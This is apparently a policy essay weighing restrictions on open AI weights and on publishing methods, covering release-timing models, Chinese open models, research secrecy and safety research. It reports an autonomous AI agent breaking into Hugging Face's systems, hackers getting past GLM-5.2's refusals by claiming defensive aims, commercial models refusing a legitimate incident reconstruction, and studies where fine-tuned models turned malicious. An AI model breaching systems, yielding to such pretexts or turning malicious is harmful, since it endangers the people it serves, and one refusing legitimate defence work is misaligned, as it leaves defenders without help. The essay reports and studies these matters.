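A defender-first window is meant to give defenders a head start before anyone else has the model. It works only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protections at rate *μ*, adversaries find substitutes at rate *a*, and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

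*μ / (μ + a) × (1 − e^(−(μ + a)τ)).*

In the baseline case, defenders deploy at a rate *μ* of 2.5 a year, so they need almost five months on average. A six-month window then succeeds about 60% of the time. If a lab gave defenders only eleven days, the gap between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights, the chance of success would be about 7%. Even a full year succeeds only 11% of the time if defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, and extending the window further would make almost no difference.

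### How the four policies compare

Commey ranks the policies by first estimating the yearly benefits of access, such as privacy, competition and local control. The model subtracts the harm from misuse and from any advantage adversaries have over defenders, with large advantages doing disproportionately more damage. It then discounts the yearly totals and subtracts a one-time penalty for irreversible losses, such as the permanent availability of released weights.

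At the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067. Safeguarded open weights are close behind at −1.112, followed by controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted weights at −1.955. So the lab may do best to wait before releasing, even when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders. Commey cautions against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is near the model's two-year maximum.

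Commey then tested 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, including the speed of substitution, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the value of broad access. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

These percentages count combinations within ranges that Commey chose. As Commey stresses, they are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access came out best in only 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges, and in 32.3% when Commey widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Commey assumes throughout that open release brings at least as much everyday benefit as controlled access, so the results carry less weight for a reader who doubts this.

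How the results change with the assumptions is more useful than the totals. Controlled access ranked first in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Faster substitution by adversaries reduced that share from 25.3% to 12.9%. The assumed benefits of access mattered at least as much, with the share falling from 31.5% when they were in the lowest quarter of their range to 6.5% when they were in the highest. Whether China can get the same model elsewhere is therefore only part of what determines the ranking.

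The company deciding whether to release a model may also prefer a different policy from the one that is best for society. Keeping the weights closed protects its subscription income but harms defenders who can't get access. If it releases them, its model can become an industry standard, and the harm from misuse falls on other people.

### GLM-5.2 and the restrictions of June 2026

Z.ai gave its paying subscribers GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026 and released the weights three days later under the MIT licence. The files take up 1.51 terabytes, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). On 12 June, the US government had used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's leading models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese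 competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had since received permission to supply Mythos 5 to certain federal agencies and companies. OpenAI had scaled back its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Anthropic's models were already closed, so the restrictions cut off hosted access, not a release of weights. The episode is still a useful case for Commey's model because a Chinese company was giving away a possible substitute during the same weeks. CAISI's test scores show that it was a better substitute for some tasks than for others. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, the version before Mythos 5.

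| Model | Building browser exploits | Solving hacking puzzles | Rewriting programs in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 39 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38 | 48 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57 | 66 | 80 |

An attacker or defender who needed Mythos-level skill at building exploits could not get it from the Chinese model GLM-5.2. But two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it about level with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

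Some security researchers worried that the restrictions would hurt defenders. One told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*) that he used frontier models to learn which attacks were becoming possible, and that losing them would make it harder to anticipate what Chinese models would do next. Axios also pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos.

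The clearest example of a defender turning to GLM-5.2 came in July, when an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The company wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey writes that Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. It then completed the reconstruction by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, without sending sensitive records to an outside company. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

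Hugging Face's experience shows that safeguards on a hosted model can block defenders as well as attackers. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that only GLM-5.2 could have done the work. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having an approved open model ready for emergencies.

The incident also weakens the argument that withholding mainly hurts defenders, because defenders can use a Chinese release too. Suppose such releases add 2 a year to both baseline rates in Commey's model. Adversaries then find substitutes at a rate of 2.95 a year and defenders at 2.70, and the adversaries' advantage under restriction falls from about 67 discounted days to 9. Withholding a model hardly delays anyone when an equally capable one will soon be free. The exceptions are defenders whose employers or governments forbid Chinese models, and those who lack the hardware.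 Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, which few small hospitals could afford.

China's government and companies didn't have to wait for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. When a state already has an adequate substitute, withholding a Western model leaves its ability unchanged, so Commey drops the state from the comparison. Safeguarded release is then better than controlled access if

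*extra benefits + harm that defenders prevent − extra misuse > ρ × one-time cost,*

with everything on the left measured per year. In the paper's baseline, the extra benefits are 0.26, the extra misuse is 0.21 and the right-hand side is 0.13. Release is therefore better if defenders use the model to prevent at least 0.08 units of harm a year. The units are arbitrary, but the calculation shows how the argument changes when the rival already has an equivalent. The decision then depends on criminals and defenders, and keeping the national lead no longer counts as a reason to withhold the model.

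China can match some Western models but not others. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, probably the most capable open model in the world at its release, so a ban on Western open weights that month would have denied China little that it couldn't already match, at least in overall ability. Releasing the weights of Mythos Preview would have given China a capability it lacked, because neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 could build exploits nearly as well.

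### Who builds on Chinese weights

If Western labs stopped releasing weights, developers who want a model they can run and modify themselves would have more reason to use a Chinese one. Qwen models had about 2.05 billion downloads from Hugging Face in the first part of 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Alibaba also gives a total of more than 3 billion downloads. Fortune (2026) describes that total as covering six months, while CCPIT describes it as a cumulative count across all platforms.

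*The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that total downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones by August 2025, and that their lead had grown to more than 400 million by March 2026. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of new adapted models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese models. Alibaba says developers have made more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models alone.

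Downloads are a poor guide to how many people use the most capable models. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time Hugging Face downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), and no model released in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. Kimi K3 has 2,800 times as many parameters as the largest models in that group.

Usage data give a better idea of what developers do with large models. OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one interface, processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of its nine most-used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion of those tokens. The other three were American and handled 19 trillion, according to 陈's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren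 Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026). Less popular models, which the two reports do not break down by country, handled the other 80 trillion.

Chinese models do less well when measured by spending. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on programming, compared with 10.1% for the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Customers seem to use cheap Chinese models for large volumes of work and pay more for American ones on harder jobs. These figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so American models' share of the whole market is probably larger.

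Chinese models became this popular while Google, OpenAI and Nvidia were still releasing weights, so restriction can't have caused most of the shift. Price explains a good deal of it. Kitson reports that Lindy, a start-up, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to save money, and that Coinbase and Shopify adopted Chinese models for the same reason. A ban would remove the remaining Western alternatives. Of the 2026 downloads of Google, Meta and Qwen models, about a quarter were of Google's and Meta's, and some of those users would presumably move to Qwen or DeepSeek. Others would pay for closed American models, or use French ones if the ban covered only the United States.

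Losing those users matters because other people's adaptations often improve the original developer's model and make it harder to displace, as CAISI noted in an analysis that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce. Gomes adds that restriction could push users in poorer countries towards providers that Western regulators can't supervise. The evidence for such a shift comes from related markets. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and 69% of the organisations in one survey knew or suspected that their staff were using forbidden chatbots. Both suggest that people look for ways around restrictions, but neither measures what users would do if Western developers withheld their weights.

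American labs could also compete for these users by releasing better open models. Early in 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that the United States could again have the most capable open models that year, even if developers used them far less than Chinese ones. He based this on the strength of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### The case against each stronger release

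People worried about misuse can accept all of this and still oppose open weights. An attacker can do more damage with a more capable model, whichever country it came from, and the best open model keeps improving. On the exploit-building test, UK AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2 at 24%. In the simulated corporate attack, K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average. Moonshot released K3's weights six weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2's.

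The models' safeguards did little to prevent this kind of use. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused during ten exploit-building tasks that did not state a harmful purpose. CAISI ran these tests with the model's refusals in place, so the results understate what an attacker could do after removing those refusals. Open models are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was less capable.

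Within days, according to Axios, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals, in some cases simply by claiming to want to protect their own company. OpenAI can close the account of a customer it catches planning an attack, but nobody can cut off a hacker who runs GLM-5.2 at home. Jason Baker, a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint, told Axios that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found so far wasn't very good, because attackers weren't yet skilled enough to do what they wanted. That may limit the damage for now, but attackers need less skill when they have better models.

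Assessing only the marginal risk of each release can hide how this harm accumulates. Suppose every new open model makes attacks 10% more damaging than the best one before it. Each lab can say that its own release adds little, and an analyst who compares each model only with its predecessor would approve it, yet after ten releases attacks are 2.6 times as damaging. The analyst would see the total increase by comparing the models with a fixed point, such as the open models of a year earlier.

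A Western lab can control only its own part of that increase. Attackers gain little if it releases a model weaker than the best Chinese one, but releasing the weights of a frontier model gives them its abilities sooner than a Chinese lab would have, probably by five to nine months, based on the lags estimated for Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview. UK AISI regards that interval as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned in July that the interval was getting shorter (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, has said the company will probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of 2026.

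## What would restriction cost Western science and recruitment?

American labs, universities and start-ups read the same papers as Chinese labs. A rule that keeps a method from Chinese labs also keeps it from these American groups, unless they can share it privately. The rule may also make some researchers less willing to work in the West.

### How secrecy slows the side that adopts it

Labs that hide their methods from one another each pay to run the same experiments. Suppose three American labs each have 10 units of compute and a Chinese lab has 1. Each American lab finds a different method that makes its compute 1.5 times as effective. If all three publish, every lab, including the Chinese one, can combine the three methods. Each American lab then has about 34 effective units and the Chinese lab has 3.4, so the ratio stays at ten to one. If all three keep their methods secret, each has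 15 effective units and the Chinese lab has 1. The American lead grows to fifteen to one, but each American lab has less than half the effective compute it would have if all three published.

The Chinese lab needs to learn only one of the three secrets to bring the ratio back to ten to one. Learning two lowers it to 6.7 to one, and learning all three lowers it to 4.4 to one. Secrecy therefore becomes a handicap if methods reach China more easily than they reach other American labs. In practice, American labs learn one another's secrets, largely by hiring one another's staff, so they duplicate less work than the example implies.

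Secrecy also keeps out people who might find mistakes. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for choosing how large a model to train with a given amount of compute, and in 2022 DeepMind showed that the rule made models too big. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in DeepMind's paper and found that one of the paper's three calculations fitted the data poorly. Its stated margins of error were so narrow that DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to justify them, and it had probably done fewer than 500. DeepMind's main advice survived, but other developers had been using the faulty equation to plan their models.

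Publication spread OpenAI's original mistake, so openness can do harm too. But if a lab makes such a mistake in private, it keeps harming the lab's work until its own staff notice.

DeepSeek got a correction of this kind for free in 2025. Its GRPO training method, as first published, divides each answer's effect on training by the answer's length. If a model writes one wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and another of 2,000, training discourages each token of the longer one half as strongly, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Zichen Liu and colleagues in Singapore pointed this out two months after DeepSeek released R1 and proposed removing the division. Mistral also avoided the bias in its version of GRPO.

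Universities improve methods that companies publish, and companies then use the improvements. In 2022 Stanford researchers found a way to run the transformer's attention step while moving much less data to and from a chip's memory, and their program, FlashAttention, became standard in industry. The next year another Stanford group simplified a method that OpenAI had published for training models on people's preferences, and Meta used the simpler version for Llama 3. Both groups built on work that a company had chosen to publish, and a restriction on publishing methods would leave universities with less of that work to build on.

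When a model's weights are closed, researchers also can't repeat their experiments on it after the company withdraws it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, a programming model used in about a hundred academic papers. It restored access for researchers after they complained.

Researchers who need weights can use Chinese ones, but a 2025 experiment showed the danger of relying on a single developer. Rulin Shao and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington, trained one of Alibaba's Qwen mathematics models by reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute's Olmo. Anyone who had tested a new training method only on Qwen might have credited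 it with gains that almost any reward would have produced. Shao's team could make the comparison because American developers had also released their weights.

These are individual cases, and there is no good estimate of how much work academics or small companies have dropped since the leading labs became more secretive. Western start-ups have been able to learn from Chinese papers instead, as Mistral did when it adopted DeepSeek's design. Their losses would be larger if China stopped publishing too.

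### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

Patents provide better evidence on the harms of compulsory secrecy. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied what happened after the US government ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret during the Second World War.

Congress gave the Patent Office this power in July 1940. An inventor who received an order could not get a patent or tell anyone about the invention without permission, and after 1941 could go to prison for two years for disclosing it. Officials issued orders for roughly one application in 25 during the war, and at the peak for more than half of those in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Any one of four agencies could trigger an order, but all four had to agree to lift it. On 30 November 1945, the government cancelled nearly all the orders at once.

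Gross asked whether secrecy reduced later invention. Patents cite earlier patents on closely related inventions, so a patent with few citations probably had few successors. Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading, because officials chose the important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year.

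The mass cancellation offered a way round this. An order on a 1940 application could last more than five years, while one on a 1945 application could last only a few months. Gross took the gap in citations between secret and ordinary patents in the same field and filing year, and looked at how it changed during the war:

*effect of a shorter order = (secret − ordinary, filed in 1945) − (secret − ordinary, filed in 1940).*

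If officials chose equally important inventions throughout, the effect of their choices is the same in both brackets and cancels out. Gross found no sign that the standard for issuing an order had changed.

For inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longest. By a related calculation, the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations in total. Secrecy most clearly affected whether a patent received even one or two citations. Gross found no detectable effect on whether a patent became heavily cited, so the study is weak evidence that secrecy held back work on the most influential inventions.

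Two checks support the result. The pattern does not appear in about 13,000 patents that officials reviewed but left public. It also does not appear in inventors' citations of their own earlier work, which secrecy should not have affected because the inventors already knew about that work.

Most of the missing inventions would have come soon afterwards. Patents with shorter orders were more likely to get citations from patents filed three or four years later, but the difference faded after that. Gross describes this as a "lost generation" of follow-on invention, after which inventors picked up the ideas again.

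Companies also changed what they worked on. Those with a large share of their wartime patent applications under secrecy were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and those without government contracts. At Du Pont, the chemical company with the most secrecy orders, almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues. By 1949, they appeared in the catalogue about as often as terms from ordinary patents.

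But the orders did keep technology out of public view. Gross traced words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and found that they rarely appeared in other patents or books until 1945, when their use jumped. This doesn't show how much Germany or Japan learned by spying or worked out for themselves.

These orders are an imperfect guide to the effects of an AI publication rule. They kept inventors from patenting their inventions and often from selling them, so some companies may have changed direction because they lost income. By contrast, a lab that withholds a training method can still sell the model. The Patent Office only began recording citations in 1947, so Gross could not count successors that reached the public before then. A wartime order could silence an inventor for years, whereas AI labs often rediscover one another's methods within months. But AI researchers build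 on new papers within weeks, so a delay of a few months could set them back considerably.

We therefore can't estimate from the study how much AI research a rule would prevent, but it gives good reason to expect some loss at home. Gross found no fall in citations for inventors who had wartime research contracts, possibly because they could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. A rule might therefore do less damage if it let approved Western labs exchange methods instead of barring all sharing between them, though a small start-up or a university would probably find it hard to get approval.

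The First World War is a test of what happens when both sides close off their research. It largely cut Allied scientists off from German and Austrian journals, and German and Austrian scientists off from Allied ones. In a 2018 study, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that scientists in fields that had depended on the best foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals after the cutoff. American AI labs now use Chinese methods too, so they would be in a similar position if China stopped publishing.

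### How much pay scientists will give up to publish

Researchers often want other people to see their work, and some will take a lower salary to make that possible. A simple comparison of salaries can hide this, because companies that let staff publish may also attract better scientists and pay them more. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided the problem by collecting all the job offers that postdoctoral biologists had received and comparing offers made to the same person. The comparison uses an equation of roughly this form:

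*ln(wageᵢⱼ) = aᵢ + b × opennessⱼ + error.*

Here *wageᵢⱼ* is what firm *j* offered scientist *i*, and *opennessⱼ* is how far the firm lets its scientists publish and choose their own research. The term *aᵢ* captures anything about the scientist, such as talent, that raises or lowers all their offers, so *b* measures how pay changes with openness.

Stern found that *b* was negative. Offers that allowed publication paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less than other offers to the same scientist. The result held when Stern left out university jobs. It disappeared without the *aᵢ* term, so more able scientists were getting offers that were both more open and better paid.

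Openness can also raise pay. A company whose scientists publish gets what Stern calls a "ticket of admission" to the research community and hears about discoveries earlier. If that makes its scientists more productive, it can afford to pay them more. In Stern's data, the scientists' taste for publishing outweighed this effect. But the study covers a small group of young biologists in the 1990s, who had trained in a culture where careers depended on papers.

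Apple came to a similar conclusion about AI researchers in 2016. It had banned them from publishing so that competitors wouldn't learn about future products, but Fortune (2016) reported that the ban had made it harder to attract top talent. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, had also said that secrecy hurt recruitment a month before Apple changed course, according to Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*. In December, Apple's director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced at the field's main conference that its staff would start to publish. SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reports that he wanted to attract and keep staff. Apple's first paper appeared before the end of the month.

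The case shows what Apple's managers believed, but there is no good measure of how much the change helped. Publishing did not stop Meta from hiring away Ruoming Pang in July 2025 with a package that Bloomberg put at more than $200 million. Pang had led the team behind Apple's language models and published detailed papers on them.

OpenAI and Anthropic look like strong counterexamples to Stern and Apple, because they keep their most valuable methods secret and still hire very well. Anthropic was the most common destination for researchers and advanced engineers leaving Google DeepMind, which publishes far more. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal.

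Stern's result would nonetheless predict high pay at secretive labs, since a company that forbids publication has to offer something else. If Stern's discount applied to a $1.5 million award, an employer that allowed publication could hire the same person for about $300,000 to $375,000 less. This estimate extrapolates a long way from biologists' salaries in the 1990s, and secrecy is at most one reason for such awards. Few people can do this work, and investors have valued the companies so highly that stock is a cheap way to pay researchers.

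In the 1990s, a biologist had to publish to keep up with the best research. Now, an AI researcher who wants to see the best methods and run experiments on tens of thousands of chips may have to join a lab that keeps this work secret. If so, secrecy helps leading labs recruit, but not universities or small companies.

After DeepMind tightened its rules on papers, former staff told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was very damaging to a researcher's career. Pay can compensate established researchers, but students and junior researchers usually build their reputations on papers, which employers use to decide whom to interview. If fewer people could publish, labs would have to rely more on personal recommendations and might miss good candidates from less famous universities.

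A national rule would also affect hiring differently from one company's policy. Apple's hiring suffered because Google and Facebook let their staff publish. If a government restricted all three, none would lose researchers to the others for that reason, and the companies might save money by not having to compete on openness. Employers not covered by the rule would gain, whether in other Western countries or in China, where DeepSeek's founder has said that openness helps his company recruit. Universities would lose the most if the rule covered them, because they can't match the companies' pay and offer freedom to publish instead.

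### Foreign researchers in American AI

The United States depends heavily on researchers from abroad. In mid-2025, Mark Zuckerberg named eleven researchers as new members of Meta's Superintelligence Labs. All were immigrants, and seven came from China. The Paulson Institute, a Chicago research group that promotes ties between the United States and China, studied larger samples of researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, an AI conference. It looked at where they took their first degrees and where they worked.

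| Among top authors at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Worked at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Worked at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Share of those at American institutions with a first degree from China | 27% | 38% |

KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives the final figure for 2022, and Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) gives the others. In 2019, only 31% of the authors at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States. A first degree is a rough guide to where somebody comes from and doesn't show their present citizenship. The numbers are also at least four years old and exclude people at secretive labs who no longer publish.

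Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tracked the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and then worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. With a sample of 100, the margin of error for the share who stayed is about seven points either way.

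That is close to the earlier record. Georgetown's CSET found that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States up to 2018 stayed for at least five years. Retention has stayed high through a period when Chinese students had trouble renewing visas and the US government brought several espionage cases against Chinese researchers that later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42% said they felt the US government had racially profiled them.

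Even if 87 of 100 researchers stay, one who leaves can still build a leading Chinese lab. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, went back to China and founded Moonshot there in 2023.

Fewer Chinese researchers may now be coming in the first place. Sheehan and Zhuang note that China's share of top authors rose quickly between 2019 and 2022 and that more of them were staying in China, although the later survey did not publish an exact figure. International enrolment in science and engineering at American institutions fell by 9% between 2024 and 2025, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. Most of this decline came from a 24% drop in master's students from India, so it is weak evidence about Chinese doctoral students.

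### DeepSeek's home-trained authors

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* appears at first to contradict the Carnegie figures. In it, Johnston and Zegart traced the careers of the 223 researchers behind DeepSeek's first five papers. In June 2026 they published an update through Stanford's Hoover Institution, adding the V3.2 and V4 papers and bringing the total to 356 researchers.

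They could trace the careers of 271 of these authors, and 145 of them (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. The same was true of ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers. Another 80 authors had some American affiliation. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them also returned to China.

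The two studies differ because they sampled different people. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked where researchers who were in the United States in 2019 later went. Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written papers for DeepSeek, so most of them were in China. Their study can't show what share of all Chinese researchers trained in America return to China, but it is good evidence about where DeepSeek finds its staff.

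DeepSeek's home-trained researchers support arguments both for and against restricting publication. Researchers who have never worked abroad can't have brought American secrets home, so Western papers may matter more to them than to researchers who have. Advocates of restriction could reasonably use this point. But DeepSeek built this workforce while American labs were publishing less, and its home-trained researchers helped produce methods that Western labs have copied. They would presumably keep producing such methods if Western labs stopped publishing.

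The 80 DeepSeek authors with American ties, most of whom now work in China, averaged 4,108 citations, more than any other group. This suggests how much training abroad helps, though a few famous papers can raise an average a lot. The median for all DeepSeek authors with citation records was 681, up from 249 the year before, partly because other researchers had been citing DeepSeek's own work.

### Why rules on foreign staff would be costly

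A publication restriction could affect these researchers even if it never mentions nationality. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even inside an American office. Published research is generally exempt, but if the government restricted a method, a lab might need a licence before showing it to a Chinese citizen on a student or work visa.

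The rule generally exempts permanent residents and citizens, so it would affect fewer people than the 38% in the NeurIPS sample. Many of the 87 people who stayed in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample have probably become permanent residents. The rule would mainly affect students and recent arrivals, whom America may already be finding harder to attract.

Licensing rules can disrupt a lab even if they apply to only a few of its researchers. Suppose 10% of researchers need a licence and the lab assigns people to teams of eight without regard to nationality. The chance that a team has at least one member who needs a licence is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The lab then has to keep the controlled work away from more than half of its teams, rearrange them, or wait for licences. It may find it easier to stop hiring people from the countries concerned.

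Some researchers would leave or never apply. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on Anthropic's Claude models, moved to Google DeepMind in 2025. Yao wrote that Anthropic's description of China as an adversarial nation accounted for about 40% of the decision. Yao moved to another American employer, but a national rule would cover both companies.

The United States has driven away an important Chinese scientist before. Qian Xuesen helped found what became NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance on suspicion of communism, then kept him in the country until 1955 while his knowledge went out of date. It then let him go to China, where he led missile development. A rule that excludes people by nationality can likewise send a rival the expertise it was meant to protect, although few researchers are as important as Qian and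 some foreign staff do pass secrets to their home governments.

### China's limits on travel

China has begun to restrict its own AI researchers' travel. *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore, says that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need government approval to travel abroad. Beijing had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists, leading academics and managers of state companies, but rarely to private firms. It selects people by how important it considers them to the country, not by seniority or employer alone. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies have asked some researchers to hand over their passports.

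The limits have since grown. Rules that took effect on 15 September allow China to stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export regulations and endanger "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives also needed approval for even short trips abroad. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an account of that report, notes that the measures do not ban all foreign travel and that it is unclear how many families they cover.

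DeepSeek and Alibaba kept releasing models while their staff were under these limits. Beijing seems to have worried about what researchers could tell people abroad before it worried about what they published, which would make sense because researchers know a lot that their papers leave out.

China's travel restrictions may hurt its own recruitment as well. Bloomberg reported that engineers who want an international career may now go abroad earlier, before they become important enough for the government to stop them. Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie's China centre, argued that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). Western labs and universities could hire some of the engineers who leave early, provided their own rules let those engineers see the research.

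## What would restriction do to AI safety research?

Safety researchers outside the big companies can rarely afford to train a strong model, so they experiment on models that others have released. A ban on releasing weights would deprive them of future Western models. A ban on methods papers would hurt them less directly, because they would know less about how companies train the models whose faults they study.

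### Which safety work needs weights

Anyone who can send questions to a hosted model can test whether it refuses dangerous requests, makes things up or helps with hacking, but other safety research needs more than the model's answers.

| Research | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Testing how a model answers and what it can do | Hosted access |
| Measuring how likely a model is to give each of several fixed answers | Token probabilities, which many companies hide |
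| Retraining a model to create a fault on purpose | Weights, or a company's paid retraining service |
| Recording or changing a model's internal calculations | Weights, or a service that runs researchers' code on the model |
| Testing whether safeguards survive tampering by someone who has the file | Weights |

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) tested how readily models side with users in different languages. It compared the token probabilities a model gave to fixed answers, because free text in a language the model writes badly would not have shown whether it was flattering the user or just confused. Closed models did not provide the full probabilities, so the study used open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters.

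Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers who have the weights can record these numbers, change some of them and see how the answer changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that behavioural tests can miss a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals, and that it isn't clear whether current interpretability methods are good enough to catch one.

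According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a model permanently unlearn dangerous abilities withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. If Western labs stopped releasing weights, they would need safeguards against tampering mainly in case their weights were stolen, but the models Chinese labs release openly would still need them.

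### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code had the same flaws but the user had requested them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The flawed code alone therefore wasn't the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

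Betley's team could retrain GPT-4o without having its weights because OpenAI let customers retrain the model on its servers. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* later used the same insecure code to retrain GPT-4.1, another closed model. But researchers who wanted to know why the effect occurred had to examine a model's internals.

OpenAI could do this with GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the effect with wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health and law. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into components people can often interpret. Of 2.1 million components, they picked the 1,000 whose activity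 had risen most and narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. One seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the retrained versions behave better. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment from a version trained on insecure code.

Outsiders can't repeat the internal part of that study because they don't have GPT-4o's weights. Giordani instead compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the version Alibaba trained to be helpful and safe, and a copy of that version retrained on insecure code. Alibaba's safety-trained version gave a low probability to an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous people. The base model and the retrained copy gave that answer much higher probabilities, which were very similar to each other. Giordani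 concluded that training on insecure code wears away a model's earlier safety training, so its old behaviour returns.

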